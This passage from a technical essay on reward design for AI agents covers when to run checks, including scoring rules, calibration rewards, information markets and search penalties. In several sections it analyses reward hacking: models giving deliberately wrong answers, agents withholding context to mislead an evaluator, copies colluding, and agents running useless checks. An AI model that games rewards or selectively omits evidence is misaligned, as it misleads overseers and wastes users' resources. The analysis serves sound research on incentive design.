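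When the set contains only one possibility, the best curve is again a V. The bridge check then gains 0.80 under the V-shaped rule, 0.503 under the quadratic rule and 0.456 under the logarithmic rule, when all three are scaled so that the expected score for honest reporting runs from 0 to 1. On this scale the quadratic rule rewards the check more than the logarithmic rule does, which reverses their ranking under the usual formulas.

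When the set contains a finite number of possibilities, the best curve consists of several straight segments, and linear programming can find it efficiently. A designer could use this method for a system that starts from a few typical levels of confidence and has a few checks to choose from.

Chen and Yu also consider an agent that keeps collecting evidence, so that each new observation changes its belief only slightly. The gain from a small change depends on how sharply the curve bends at the current belief:

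gain ≈ ½ × H″(*b*) × (variance of the change in belief)

Here H″ is the curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends. If small changes of a given size could occur at any belief, the worst case is where the curve bends least. The quadratic curve bends equally everywhere, and Chen and Yu prove that it is the single best choice among smooth curves.

The result is different for an agent that estimates the bias of a coin by flipping it. Suppose it starts by treating all values of the bias as equally likely. After *n* flips, one more flip changes its belief *b* by an amount with variance of about *b*(1 − *b*)/(*n* + 3)², so the belief moves less when it is near 0 or 1. To keep the gain constant across beliefs, the curve has to bend more near 0 and 1, and the logarithmic curve does so by exactly the right amount. With both scores on Chen and Yu's scale, another flip at a belief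 of 0.5 gains about 1.4 times as much under the quadratic score as under the logarithmic one, but at 0.98 it gains about nine times as much under the logarithmic score.

The logarithmic score therefore suits a system that should keep looking for rare errors when it is already fairly sure, provided its evidence resembles repeated samples. The bridge check's evidence does not, because one verdict can move the belief from 0.70 to 0.206, a far larger change than these two theorems cover.

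### Scoring for precision

A designer may care more about the accuracy of the final forecast than about the gain from one observation. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) presents work on this problem with George Noarov and Matthew Weinberg. In their model, a forecaster predicts whether a biased coin will land heads, starting with all biases equally likely. The forecaster can buy practice flips at a fixed cost each, deciding after every flip whether to buy another, and maximizes expected score minus total cost. Each scoring rule has an incentivization index, a single number that can be used to rank the rules by the error of the resulting forecasts as the cost per flip approaches zero. They also find the rule with the best index. That rule depends on how the designer measures error, for example by its absolute size or its square.

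Under the ordinary quadratic score, the approximation for small changes implies that a forecaster with a belief near 0.5 gains about 0.25/*n*² from another flip. If each flip reduces its reward by 0.0001, it should stop after about 50 flips, with a typical error of 0.07. Halving the error takes four times as many flips, which are worthwhile only if the designer divides the deduction per flip by 16 or multiplies the score by 16. Once a system has collected a fair amount of evidence, increasing the score therefore adds little precision.

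### Agents that dislike risk

All these results assume that the agent cares only about its average payment. Liu and Saona show how this assumption can fail with a quadratic payment of 100 × [1 − (*q* − *a*)²]. An analyst who believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success and reports 0.75 receives 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 for certain. A sufficiently cautious analyst would prefer that, so the quadratic rule no longer gives such an analyst a reason to report honestly.

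The model has one signal, whose distribution the principal and agent both know, and payments between 0 and 1. The agent values an amount of money *z* at −e^(−θ*z*), where θ measures its dislike of risk. The principal knows θ but not the cost of the signal, and wants the agent to be willing to acquire it at as high a cost as possible. With two outcomes, the best rule again has one set of payments for reports below the starting belief and another for reports above it. These payments depend only on the starting belief and θ, so the principal does not need to know how reliable the signal is.

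Liu and Saona construct the rule by treating each payment in the table of two bets as the chance of winning 1 in a lottery, then replacing it with the certain amount that the agent values as much as that lottery. For θ = 1, the payment of 0.57 becomes 0.45, and the others stay the same. The highest price at which the agent would run the bridge check rises from 0.24 to 0.32, because checking also makes its payment less uncertain. For a very large θ, this price instead falls towards zero.

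A principal who doesn't know the agent's risk aversion θ needs a rule that rewards honesty at every level of it. Liu and Saona prove that such a rule can depend on little more than which outcome the agent considers more likely. This is a serious limit when paying people for forecasts, but it matters less for standard reinforcement learning, which corresponds to θ = 0.

### Calibration rewards for language models

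Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models with a proper score, using a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence *q*. Its reward is

*a* − (*q* − *a*)²

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer stated with confidence 0.7 earns 0.91, and a wrong one loses 0.49.

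Damani and colleagues prove that, under this combination, a model gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. If it states its true confidence in an answer that has a probability *p* of being right, its average reward is *p*². A model can still get a perfect confidence score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero, but its total reward is then zero.

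The proof requires a bounded score. If the logarithmic score replaced the squared error, a model with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers gave the model both, one or neither of these paragraphs, mixed with irrelevant ones, so it often lacked the evidence it needed. They compared RLCR with a reward for correctness alone, and with a second model trained to estimate the first one's confidence. In the table, discrimination is the probability that a right answer receives a higher confidence than a wrong one, and assigning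 confidence at random would score 0.5.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Six other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
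| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Much of this improvement came from lowering the model's overall confidence. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated a confidence of 0.621 would have no calibration error and an average squared error of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR and 0.37 for the correctness reward. The discrimination of 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned to tell good answers from bad ones, though far from perfectly. On unfamiliar datasets the calibration error was still 0.21, too high to calculate the value of a check very accurately.

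In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Later work builds on the same formula. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds confidence the model expresses during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach to models that reason about a distribution of answers.

None of the RLCR experiments let the model search for the missing paragraphs, so they don't show whether the reward encourages checks. In theory, it encourages them weakly. The bridge check would raise the average reward from 0.49 to 0.616, the same gain of 0.126 as under the quadratic score. This is still better than a reward for correctness alone, which gives no benefit for a check that only exposes bad drafts.

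Putting more weight on the squared error would increase the gain, but a weight above 1 breaks the guarantee against deliberate errors. At a weight of 3.7, which would make the gain match the check's value to the user, a deliberately wrong answer would score higher than any honest answer with less than a 73% chance of being right, including the bridge draft at 70%. Multiplying the whole reward by 3.7 while leaving the deduction for the check unchanged produces the same gain and keeps the guarantee.

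### When the evaluator knows less than the system

Scoring rules work only if someone can eventually establish whether the answer was right. For many tasks nobody can, so training relies on an evaluator, who usually knows less than the system, to judge how useful the system's information is. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) proposes a reward for this situation.

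A simpler approach is to let the evaluator inspect the information and then reward the system according to how much the information seems to be worth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a counterexample. An evaluator initially gives an event a 10% chance. The system knows a striking fact that would raise the forecast to 40%, and a piece of context that would bring it back down to 20%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the striking fact alone seems to improve the forecast's expected score by 0.31, while both pieces together seem to improve it by only 0.04. The system therefore gets a higher reward by leaving out the context.

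The striking fact alone makes the forecast worse, moving it from 10% to 40% and lowering the expected score by 0.05 when judged by the better-informed probability of 20%. An evaluator who inspects information before setting the reward can therefore reward a system for misleading them, even if everything the system reveals is true. A research agent rewarded this way could report the one page that supports its draft and omit the page that casts doubt on it.

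Their alternative rewards the marginal value of information. Several copies of the system, with the same knowledge, take turns adding a piece of information or passing. After each turn, the evaluator records the decision they would now make. When a copy passes because nothing it could add would be worth its price, the evaluator uses everything revealed so far to judge how much each change of decision helped. Each copy earns the value of the change it caused, minus the price of its information.

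In the forecasting example, a copy that reveals only the striking fact can expect another to add the context. The first copy then earns −0.05 and the second earns 0.09, before prices are subtracted. In the bridge example, with the original payoffs, the reward would be 1.38 for a "wrong" verdict, which prevents a bad answer, and zero for a "right" verdict, which changes nothing. The average is 0.47, which is the value of the check. Unlike the quadratic and logarithmic scores, this reward is therefore already on the user's scale.

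Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh analyse the process as a game in which each copy anticipates the others' moves. In equilibrium, the first copy reveals information that no later copy can profitably correct, and the others pass. The possibility of correction is enough to keep the first copy from misleading the evaluator. The process must allow as many turns as needed, because a fixed number of copies could collude to increase their total reward.

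The evaluator also has to remember what they learn while judging other information. Suppose someone is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. They learn that legumes are toxic, that rice is unhealthy and that boiling removes the toxins. If they use the fact about boiling only to judge whether the warning about legumes is worth having, and then forget it, they will choose rice. Recursive inspection, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's protocol for information markets, therefore carries all purchased information forward to the final decision.

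The marginal-value reward has a weakness, which its designers illustrate with a second example. A true claim would lead the evaluator to the better of two options, but a cheap rebuttal makes the claim look false, and the evidence that defeats the rebuttal costs 100. The first copy predicts the rebuttal and predicts that nobody will pay for the evidence against it, so it withholds the claim and the evaluator chooses the worse option. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the evaluator's loss can never exceed the price of defending the right answer, but have not yet done so.

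The analysis also assumes that the evaluator updates beliefs perfectly and that the copies reason all the way to the end of the game. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh built a working server for the market protocol but did not train a model with the marginal-value reward.

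## Charging and crediting the checks that are run

Payoffs and confidence scores can make a useful check worthwhile, but they don't discourage a useless one. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *SAAS* by training a search agent with a reward for right answers alone. By step 50 of training, the model searched on almost every question, including ones it could answer from memory. Eventually about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. To prevent this, the designer has to decide how much reward to deduct for a check and which checks to deduct it for.

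### Where the price comes from

The bridge example deducts 0.1 from the reward for a check. Because a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, the deduction should equal the cost of the check divided by the value of a right answer, with both in the same currency. *ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fee of $0.50 per thousand calls to a search service. If a right answer is worth a dollar, the deduction for a search should be 0.0005. A deduction of 0.1 would imply that a right answer is worth half a cent.

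Asking the user a question costs far more than the search. If reading and answering it takes 20 seconds and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, the question costs about 17 cents, over 300 times as much. A single price for all checks would therefore be badly wrong for at least one of them.

Fees, delay and the burden on the user also add up in different ways. Fees depend on the number of calls, while delay depends on how many calls the system makes one after another. Three searches run at the same time incur three fees but keep the user waiting about as long as one. A charge for delay should therefore be based on rounds of calls or seconds. The burden on a user may grow faster than the number of questions, since a fourth question in a row is more annoying than the first. The designer can reflect this by charging more for each successive question.

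The developer usually pays the search fees, while the user has to wait and answer the system's questions. A reward that charges only for the developer's fees would train the system to ask the user for facts it could have looked up.

### Five ways to charge

The simplest method is a fixed deduction, which subtracts the same amount from the reward for each check. A multiplicative discount multiplies the final payoff by a factor below one for each check, as in Calibrate-Then-Act. A hard budget allows checks without a deduction up to a limit and then blocks further checks. A scaled budget allows more checks without a deduction on tasks that need more of them. An excess charge applies a deduction only to checks beyond the number that a successful attempt needed.

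The table shows what each method would pay in the bridge example after three checks.

| Method | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Fixed deduction of 0.1 | 0.70 | −2.30 | −0.30 |
| Discount of 0.9 per check | 0.73 | −1.46 | 0 |
| Hard budget of three checks | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.1 for each check beyond a task budget of two | 0.90 | −2.10 | −0.10 |
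| 0.1 for each check beyond one, on right answers only | 0.80 | −2 | 0 |

If each check really leaves the user 0.1 worse off, only the fixed deduction gives the correct total in every column. The other methods suit cases where the loss is different, or make training easier.

A hard budget suits a real limit on capacity, such as a deadline or a cap on the number of calls, but it gives the system no reason to stop before the budget runs out. With three free checks from independent sources, a system could use all three, give its draft if at least two verdicts were "right", and earn 0.66 on average. Subtracting 0.1 for each check would leave the user with 0.36, compared with 0.478 under the best plan for a budget of three.

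A hard budget that is too small can also ruin training. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a search agent with a limit on how much text it could accumulate per question. When they halved the limit from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens (word fragments that models process), the share of attempts that produced a valid answer fell from 99.9% to 67.0%, and accuracy on XBench, a test of difficult web searches, fell from 59.8% to 22.8%. During training with the smaller limit, the model made far fewer searches and its reward dropped almost to zero, probably because many attempts hit the limit before they could earn any reward.

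### What a discount does to wrong and withheld answers

A discount is a reasonable model of delay when a right answer loses value over time, but a poor model of fees or attention, because it leaves a reward of zero unchanged. If abstaining earns zero, a system that abstains after ten searches gets the same reward as one that abstains at once, even though someone paid for the searches.

In the bridge example, a discount of 0.9 reduces the expected payoff of checking from 0.57 to 0.513, which amounts to a charge of 0.057. At a belief of 0.2, the discount lowers the expected payoff of checking only from 0.02 to 0.018. This is still better than abstaining at once, so training would encourage the check, even though a user who pays 0.1 for it would lose 0.08 on average. More generally, when the alternative is to abstain for a payoff of 0, a discount never deters a check with a positive expected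 payoff.

Negative payoffs cause a worse problem. One check turns a loss of 2 into a loss of 1.8, and a second turns it into 1.62. Each check reduces the penalty for a wrong answer, whether or not the system uses the result.

This matters when a system answers although it should abstain, as many models do early in training. Suppose its draft answer has a 0.4 chance of being right. The system earns −0.80 on average if it answers at once, −0.47 if it runs five useless checks first, and −0.10 if it runs twenty. Training could therefore teach it to run useless checks before giving bad answers instead of abstaining.

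A designer can avoid this more simply by subtracting the charge for a check instead of discounting, or by discounting only positive payoffs. Another option might be to add 2 to every payoff, so that right, wrong and withheld answers earn 3, 0 and 2. Adding a constant doesn't change which action is best when there is no discount, but with a discount of 0.9 it raises the effective charge for the bridge check from 0.057 to 0.257, because the discount now takes a tenth of a larger total.

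### Uniform charges in training

OTC (2025) is an early method that penalizes tool use to make agents more efficient. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning When Not to Act* that such penalties also suppress useful calls on hard questions. Two experiments seem to support this objection.

Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty to each search. The model searched much less, but its accuracy stayed below that of a model trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. They attribute these results to the penalty staying fixed while the right amount of searching kept changing. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

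That explanation fits a fixed limit on searches better than a fixed penalty per search, which leaves the system free to search less as its knowledge improves. More likely, the model has to learn how to use search results before searching can raise its reward, and until then the penalty makes every search look like a loss. The size of the penalty also matters, so the collapse does not show that a penalty based on the real cost of searching would fail.

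Yan and colleagues studied agents that answer questions about images and can search for text or for similar images. They tested a discount that multiplied the reward for a right answer by 0.9 if the agent had used any tool, however many times. Averaged over five benchmarks, the agent trained with the discount used tools on 82% of questions and answered 47.7% correctly. An agent trained without it used tools on almost every question and answered 52.6% correctly.

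A necessary search can still be worthwhile under the discount, though they argue that it is contradictory because it penalizes a search even when the question requires one. A right answer with a search earns 90% of the full amount, while a wrong answer without one earns nothing for correctness. Searching is therefore better whenever it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about 11% in relative terms. The loss of accuracy shows either that training did not find the best policy under the discount, or that each skipped search would have helped only slightly but the losses added up.

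The training algorithm may explain part of this. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can erase the effect of a reward's size, as He and colleagues found for wrong-answer penalties. Suppose all eight responses to an easy question are right, but half used one search and half used two. After the division, the responses with one search score +1 and those with two score −1, whether the charge per search is 0.1 or 0.0005. Even a tiny charge then affects training on this question as strongly as the difference between right and wrong answers does on others. Designers who base the charge on the real cost of a search should therefore use a version of the algorithm that omits the division.

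### Charging only for excess checks

Tang and colleagues replaced the uniform penalty with one that depends on whether the model needs to search. During training, their method, SAAS, has the current model attempt each question several times with search and several times without. If at least two attempts without search are correct, SAAS classifies the question as not needing search. If no attempt without search is correct but at least one with search is, it classifies the question as needing search. Otherwise it leaves the question unclassified and applies no penalty.

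The main reward is the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference answer. For fully correct answers only, SAAS then deducts

α × *N* if the question needs no search

α × max(0, *N* − *N*min) if searching is necessary

where *N* is the number of searches in the attempt, *N*min is the fewest searches in any correct attempt, and α is the charge per search.

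Subtracting *N*min protects the reward for right answers to hard questions. Suppose a question needs 12 searches and α is 0.1. A fixed deduction per search would leave a right answer with −0.2, less than the 0 for giving up at once. Under SAAS it earns the full 1. This is an improvement if α is only meant to discourage waste, because the model isn't taught to abandon hard questions. But if each search really reduces the answer's value to the user by a tenth, giving up is the right choice.

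SAAS also trains the model on accuracy alone at first and begins the deductions when accuracy stops improving. When the deductions began in one run, the average number of searches fell from about 2 to below 1, while accuracy dipped slightly and then held steady.

Tang and colleagues compared SAAS with several other methods on seven question-answering datasets. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SAAS reached 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question. The most accurate alternative, HiPRAG, which rewards individual search steps, reached 43.6% with 1.89 searches. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SAAS was slightly less accurate than HiPRAG (48.7% versus 49.8%) but used fewer than half as many searches. SAAS still searched on 46% of the questions that the larger model could answer from memory.

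Delaying the charge for searches and classifying the questions repeatedly both improved the smaller model's accuracy. Charging from the start reduced its accuracy to 40.9%, although the model used only slightly fewer searches. Classifying the questions only once, before training, reduced accuracy to 42.8%. The first result supports the explanation that a model must learn to search well before it learns to search less.

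EAPO, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses a discount that becomes weaker on harder questions. For each question, the model makes 16 attempts, at least two of them without tools. The difficulty *d* is the share of attempts that fail. The reward for each attempt is then

[*d* + (1 − *d*) × e^(−β(*c* − *c*min))] × original reward

where *c* is the number of tool calls, *c*min is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the discount. If β is 0.1 and 15 of the 16 attempts are right, one extra call reduces the reward by 8.9%. If only two are right, it reduces the reward by 1.2%.

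The weaker discount makes sense when few attempts succeed, because training then needs to preserve whatever works. But it does not reflect real costs, since a search fee is the same for easy and hard questions. EAPO also gives −1 for badly formatted output, and its formulas discount that penalty too, so extra calls reduce it, just as they reduce a loss in the bridge example.

On questions requiring knowledge from several documents, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with EAPO scored 51.6 on F1 with 2.08 calls per question, while ordinary GRPO scored 46.8 with 2.87 calls. In mathematics, EAPO was more accurate than GRPO but made about as many calls (0.99 per problem, compared with 0.96). Before this training, the model solved 90.2% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without tools. After training with EAPO, it solved 92.0% and still made about one call per problem. EAPO therefore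 reduced searching on hard questions more than it reduced needless calculation on easy ones, although the needless calculation was the original complaint.

### Scaling the budget to the task

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained models to carry out tasks using simulated services such as banking and email. Each training task came with a list of the tool calls it required. Part of the reward depended on the share of these calls that the model made, which encouraged it to make many calls in the hope of covering the list. To counter this, they added a penalty for exceeding a budget:

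penalty = 0.5 × max(0, *n* − *B*) / *B*

Here *n* is the number of calls the model made, and the budget *B* is 1.5 times the number of required calls, rounded up. A task that requires four calls has a budget of six, so a model that makes eight incurs a penalty of 0.167. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so it lowers the reward by 0.025. The weight is small to avoid discouraging exploration early in training, so it does not reflect the cost of a call.

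The table compares this penalty with two alternatives on three tests of tool use, for the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| Penalty | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required calls plus half | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Required calls only | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

A budget with no room for extra calls did worse than no penalty on two of the three tests. This makes sense, because an agent in an unfamiliar system often has to look around before it can act. But the evidence is weak. Scores on the first test differed by at most about 6.6 points across the settings compared. When Abdelaziz and colleagues generated the training tasks with a different language model, the score on that test fell by 6.4 points, and they described the results as within noise.

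The method also depends on knowing how many calls each task requires. A designer who writes the tasks can supply this number, but nobody knows it in advance for an open-ended research question.

### Rewarding the right decision to check

A designer can reward the system for calling tools only when a question needs them, instead of penalizing calls. Yan and colleagues had the untrained model try each training question eight times without tools. They labelled the question "tool-free" if any attempt was right and "tool-required" if all of them failed. During training, a right answer earned 0.7, a decision to use or skip tools that matched the label earned 0.2, and correct formatting earned 0.1.

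The table gives averages over their five benchmarks.

| Reward for using tools | Accuracy | Questions with a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 99.8% |
| Discount of 0.9 for using any tool | 47.7% | 81.9% |
| Bonus for any tool call | 48.8% | 99.6% |
| Bonus of 0.2 for matching the label | 52.8% | 88.8% |
| Bonus of 0.3 for matching the label | 49.5% | 89.1% |

The bonus for any tool call led the agent to use tools on almost every question, as the reward for accuracy alone had done. It also reduced accuracy, presumably because the agent could collect the bonus with a careless search. The bonus for matching the label preserved accuracy and cut the share of questions with a tool call by 11 percentage points. Raising this bonus from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered average accuracy by more than three points, although Yan and colleagues describe the result as robust to changes in the weights.

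The labels are crude because a question can count as tool-free even when the model usually gets it wrong. If a model answers a question correctly in 30% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 94%, so the question will almost certainly count as tool-free. Leaving aside formatting, answering from memory then earns 0.2 for the decision and an average of 0.21 for accuracy. Searching earns more only if it raises the chance of a right answer above about 59%. The reward therefore discourages a search that would raise it from 30% to 55%, however little time or compute the search takes.

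*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also rewards decisions that match labels and again deducts nothing for calls. Its method, TRUST, covers four actions: answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, and saying that the request is impossible. The correct action earns 3 points. Confusing a direct answer with a tool call, or asking for information with saying that the request is impossible, earns 2, and any other mistake earns 1.

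TRUST multiplies these points by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the model's certainty. It calculates the factor from the perplexity of the correct and incorrect decisions. Perplexity is lower for responses to which the model assigns more probability. The factor is 0.5 if both decisions have the same perplexity and rises towards 1 as the correct decision's perplexity falls below the incorrect one's. Zhou and colleagues added the factor because ordinary training on decisions had made the model confident in its mistakes, raising the share of cases in which it made a wrong decision with low uncertainty from 34.5% to 70.2%.

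The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on When2Call, a test of whether models choose the right kind of action.

| Training | Accuracy | Unsupported tool calls | Unjustified direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% |
| Reward for correct decisions | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% |
| TRUST | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% |

Compared with ordinary training on decisions, TRUST cut unjustified answers by about four fifths but tripled the rate of unsupported tool calls. The reward gives both mistakes the same credit, so it can't be used to judge whether this is a good tradeoff. It probably is under the payoffs in the bridge example, where a made-up answer loses 2 and a needless search loses 0.1, but it would be a bad one if the needless call sent money or deleted a file. A designer who uses labels still needs payoffs to decide how much to penalize each kind of mistake.

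### Credit for effort

Some tasks call for more checking than a model does on its own. A search engine may return nothing useful for one spelling of a name and the right page for another. Nong and colleagues wanted their agent to keep rewording its searches in such cases, so they paid it a bonus for tool calls:

bonus = min(0.005 × number of calls, 0.15) × answer reward

A fully correct answer earns 0.9, plus a bonus of 0.0045 for each search call, up to 0.135 after 30 calls. A wrong answer earns no bonus, so the agent gains nothing from searching alone. Each detected piece of repeated content lowers the reward by 0.05, which cancels the bonus for about 11 calls.

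Tying the bonus to correctness keeps an agent from earning it with a wrong answer, but an agent that has found the right answer still earns more if it keeps searching. The risk is greatest on easy questions, where extra searches are least useful. Nong and colleagues scale rewards within each group of attempts, as GRPO does. When every attempt at a question is equally correct and well formatted, the rewards differ only by the number of calls, up to the limit of 30, so even a small bonus can strongly encourage more searching.

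Accuracy on XBench rose from 51.1% before training to 59.8% after it, but this doesn't show that the bonus helped, because the researchers also changed the agent's record of its work to keep all of its reasoning but the full text of only the five latest search results. An agent trained with the same bonus but without this change made 29.5 calls per question, compared with 54.9 for the final version. Calls beyond 30 add nothing to the bonus, so it cannot directly explain them. The shorter record of past results probably made longer searches practical.

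### Credit for finding evidence

A bonus can also depend on what a check finds. Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, reward searches that return text resembling the correct answer. They call this an information-gain reward, but it does not measure a fall in entropy. For short answers, a search scores 1 if the retrieved passages contain the correct answer and 0 otherwise. For long answers, the score is the F1 overlap between the passages and the correct answer. The agent receives half the score of its best search, plus the reward for its own answer.

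Removing this bonus lowered the agent's F1 score on all four datasets. The score fell from 40.3 to 37.8 on TopiOCQA, which has short answers, and from 30.1 to 17.6 on INSCIT, which has longer ones. The decline on INSCIT was smaller, from 58.5 to 54.8, when a language model graded the answers by meaning. Part of the bonus's large F1 gain on INSCIT may therefore have come from wording that overlapped more with the reference answers.

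This bonus suits searches that look for an answer, but it would reward the wrong results when a search checks a draft answer, as in the bridge example. A search for the bridge and the engineer together will usually find pages that name the correct designer if the draft is right, and the system will get the bonus. If the draft is wrong, the search will usually find nothing, and the system will get no bonus. Yet the check is useful only when it stops a wrong draft, because a confirmation doesn't change the decision.

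The agent's bonus is the score of its best search only, so another search can raise the bonus but never lower it. The designer therefore still needs a charge to make the agent stop searching.

Mo and colleagues also reward the agent for asking the user questions. Where the training data calls for a clarifying question or a refusal to answer, the agent earns 1 for taking that action and loses 0.5 otherwise, again with half weight. With this reward, the agent asked for clarification in 83% of the cases that called for it, compared with 4% without the reward. Refusals improved much less, from 1% to 12%.

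In the tests, the researchers used the agent's own clarifying question to improve the search and to replace the original question, and F1 rose by 5.8 points. They did not measure what a user's reply would add. A reward for questions that uncover missing evidence has to depend on what the reply changes, as the marginal-value reward of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh does.

### Credit for information gain

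In sequential experimental design, a researcher chooses each experiment based on earlier results. A common reward for each experiment is its reduction in entropy, and these rewards add up to the total uncertainty removed. This suits experiments whose goal is knowledge, but an agent preparing to answer one question will run useless checks if it is rewarded this way.

Suppose the designer adds 1 point per bit of information to the payoffs in the bridge example, and the system's belief is 0.95, so the check has no value. The check still provides 0.115 bits on average, which earns a credit of 0.115 points, more than the charge of 0.1. Answering at once earns 0.85, while checking first earns 0.85 − 0.1 + 0.115 = 0.865, so training encourages the check. Over 100 such questions, the user loses 10 points to checks and receives exactly the same answers.

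The same problem arises with the archive search at a belief of 0.70. The search brings 0.038 bits of information but cannot change the decision, so the system would run it whenever the charge was below 0.038. With a lower bonus, the system would run fewer useless checks, but it would still have an incentive to run those whose charge was smaller than the bonus they earned.

Crediting only reductions in uncertainty makes things worse. Suppose one source returns "wrong" and the next returns "right". The belief falls from 0.70 to 0.206 and then rises back to 0.70. The first verdict reduces entropy by 0.148 bits and the second raises it by the same amount. If the designer ignores increases, the system earns 0.148 even though the two verdicts left the belief unchanged overall.

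### Potential-based shaping

Shaping means adding rewards to guide learning. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when these added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They cite an earlier experiment in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because it earned a reward for moving towards a goal and lost nothing for moving away.

Their solution assigns each state a number, called its potential. The state covers everything relevant to future decisions, which here means what the system has seen and how much budget remains. Each step from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns a bonus of

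γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor that the learning problem applies to future rewards. This γ is 1 in the bridge example. The bonuses then cancel along the way, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Their sum is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the potential is zero at every ending, the sum is the same whatever the system does, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of bonus can guarantee this in every problem.

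The information bonus would satisfy this rule if the designer took it back at the end. The potential would be the number of bits by which the system has reduced its uncertainty since the start. The system would gain credit when a check reduces its uncertainty and lose credit when a check increases it. When the system answers or abstains, the potential would return to zero, which removes the remaining credit. At a belief of 0.95, the system would then gain 0.115 on average from the bridge check and lose it when it answers. Only the 0.1 charge for the check would remain, so skipping the check is better.

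Shaping can still help by bringing rewards forward. In the parcel example, checking the first stored detail only loses 0.1 until the system has learned to check the second. Suppose the potential is the expected payoff of the best plan from each state. This is 0.20 at the start, 0.50 after the first detail proves correct and 0 after it proves wrong. The first check then earns

−0.1 + 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.20 = 0

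while abstaining at once earns 0 − 0.20 = −0.20. The system can learn that the first check is better before it has learned what to do next. With this potential, the best action always earns 0 on average, and any other action loses exactly its regret.

Calculating such a potential requires the exact plan, which is available only in small problems. A rough estimate cannot change the best policy, though it may slow learning.

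Potential-based shaping has no effect under the usual form of GRPO, which gives each response a single score for the whole episode. All responses to a prompt start from the same state, so they all receive the same total bonus, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average score. Shaping helps only algorithms that assign credit to individual steps.

The bonuses of Nong and colleagues and Mo and colleagues do affect training because the system keeps them at the end, so they also change which policy is best. A designer may accept this if the model would otherwise never learn to search well. To limit the damage, the designer could follow SAAS and use one reward while the model learns to search and another to make it efficient. The second stage could replace the bonus with the penalty for checks, so that training ends with a reward that reflects both the value of checks and the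 resources they use.

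## What to do about affordable checks that were not run

The reward terms covered so far encourage a system to run checks, but none applies directly when it skips one. A designer can add a term that does, but it is hard to do this without also training the system to run checks that aren't worth running.

The table shows the average reward for giving the draft without checking in the bridge example, under six treatments and at two prices. The check's value is 0.47, so it is worthwhile at a price of 0.1 but not at 0.5.

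| Treatment of the omitted check | Price 0.1 (checking earns 0.47) | Price 0.5 (checking earns 0.07) | Best action at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate term | 0.10 | 0.10 | Answer |
| Flat charge of 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.10 | Check |
| Charge equal to regret | −0.27 | 0.10 | Answer |
| Charge when the check would have helped | −0.413 | −0.305 | Check |
| Score by the omitted check's result | −0.02 | −0.02 | Check |
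| Assume the worst result | −2 | −2 | Check |

All six lead the system to run the check at the lower price. At the higher price, four still do, even though the check leaves the user 0.03 worse off on average than an immediate answer.

### Omitted, unavailable and failed checks

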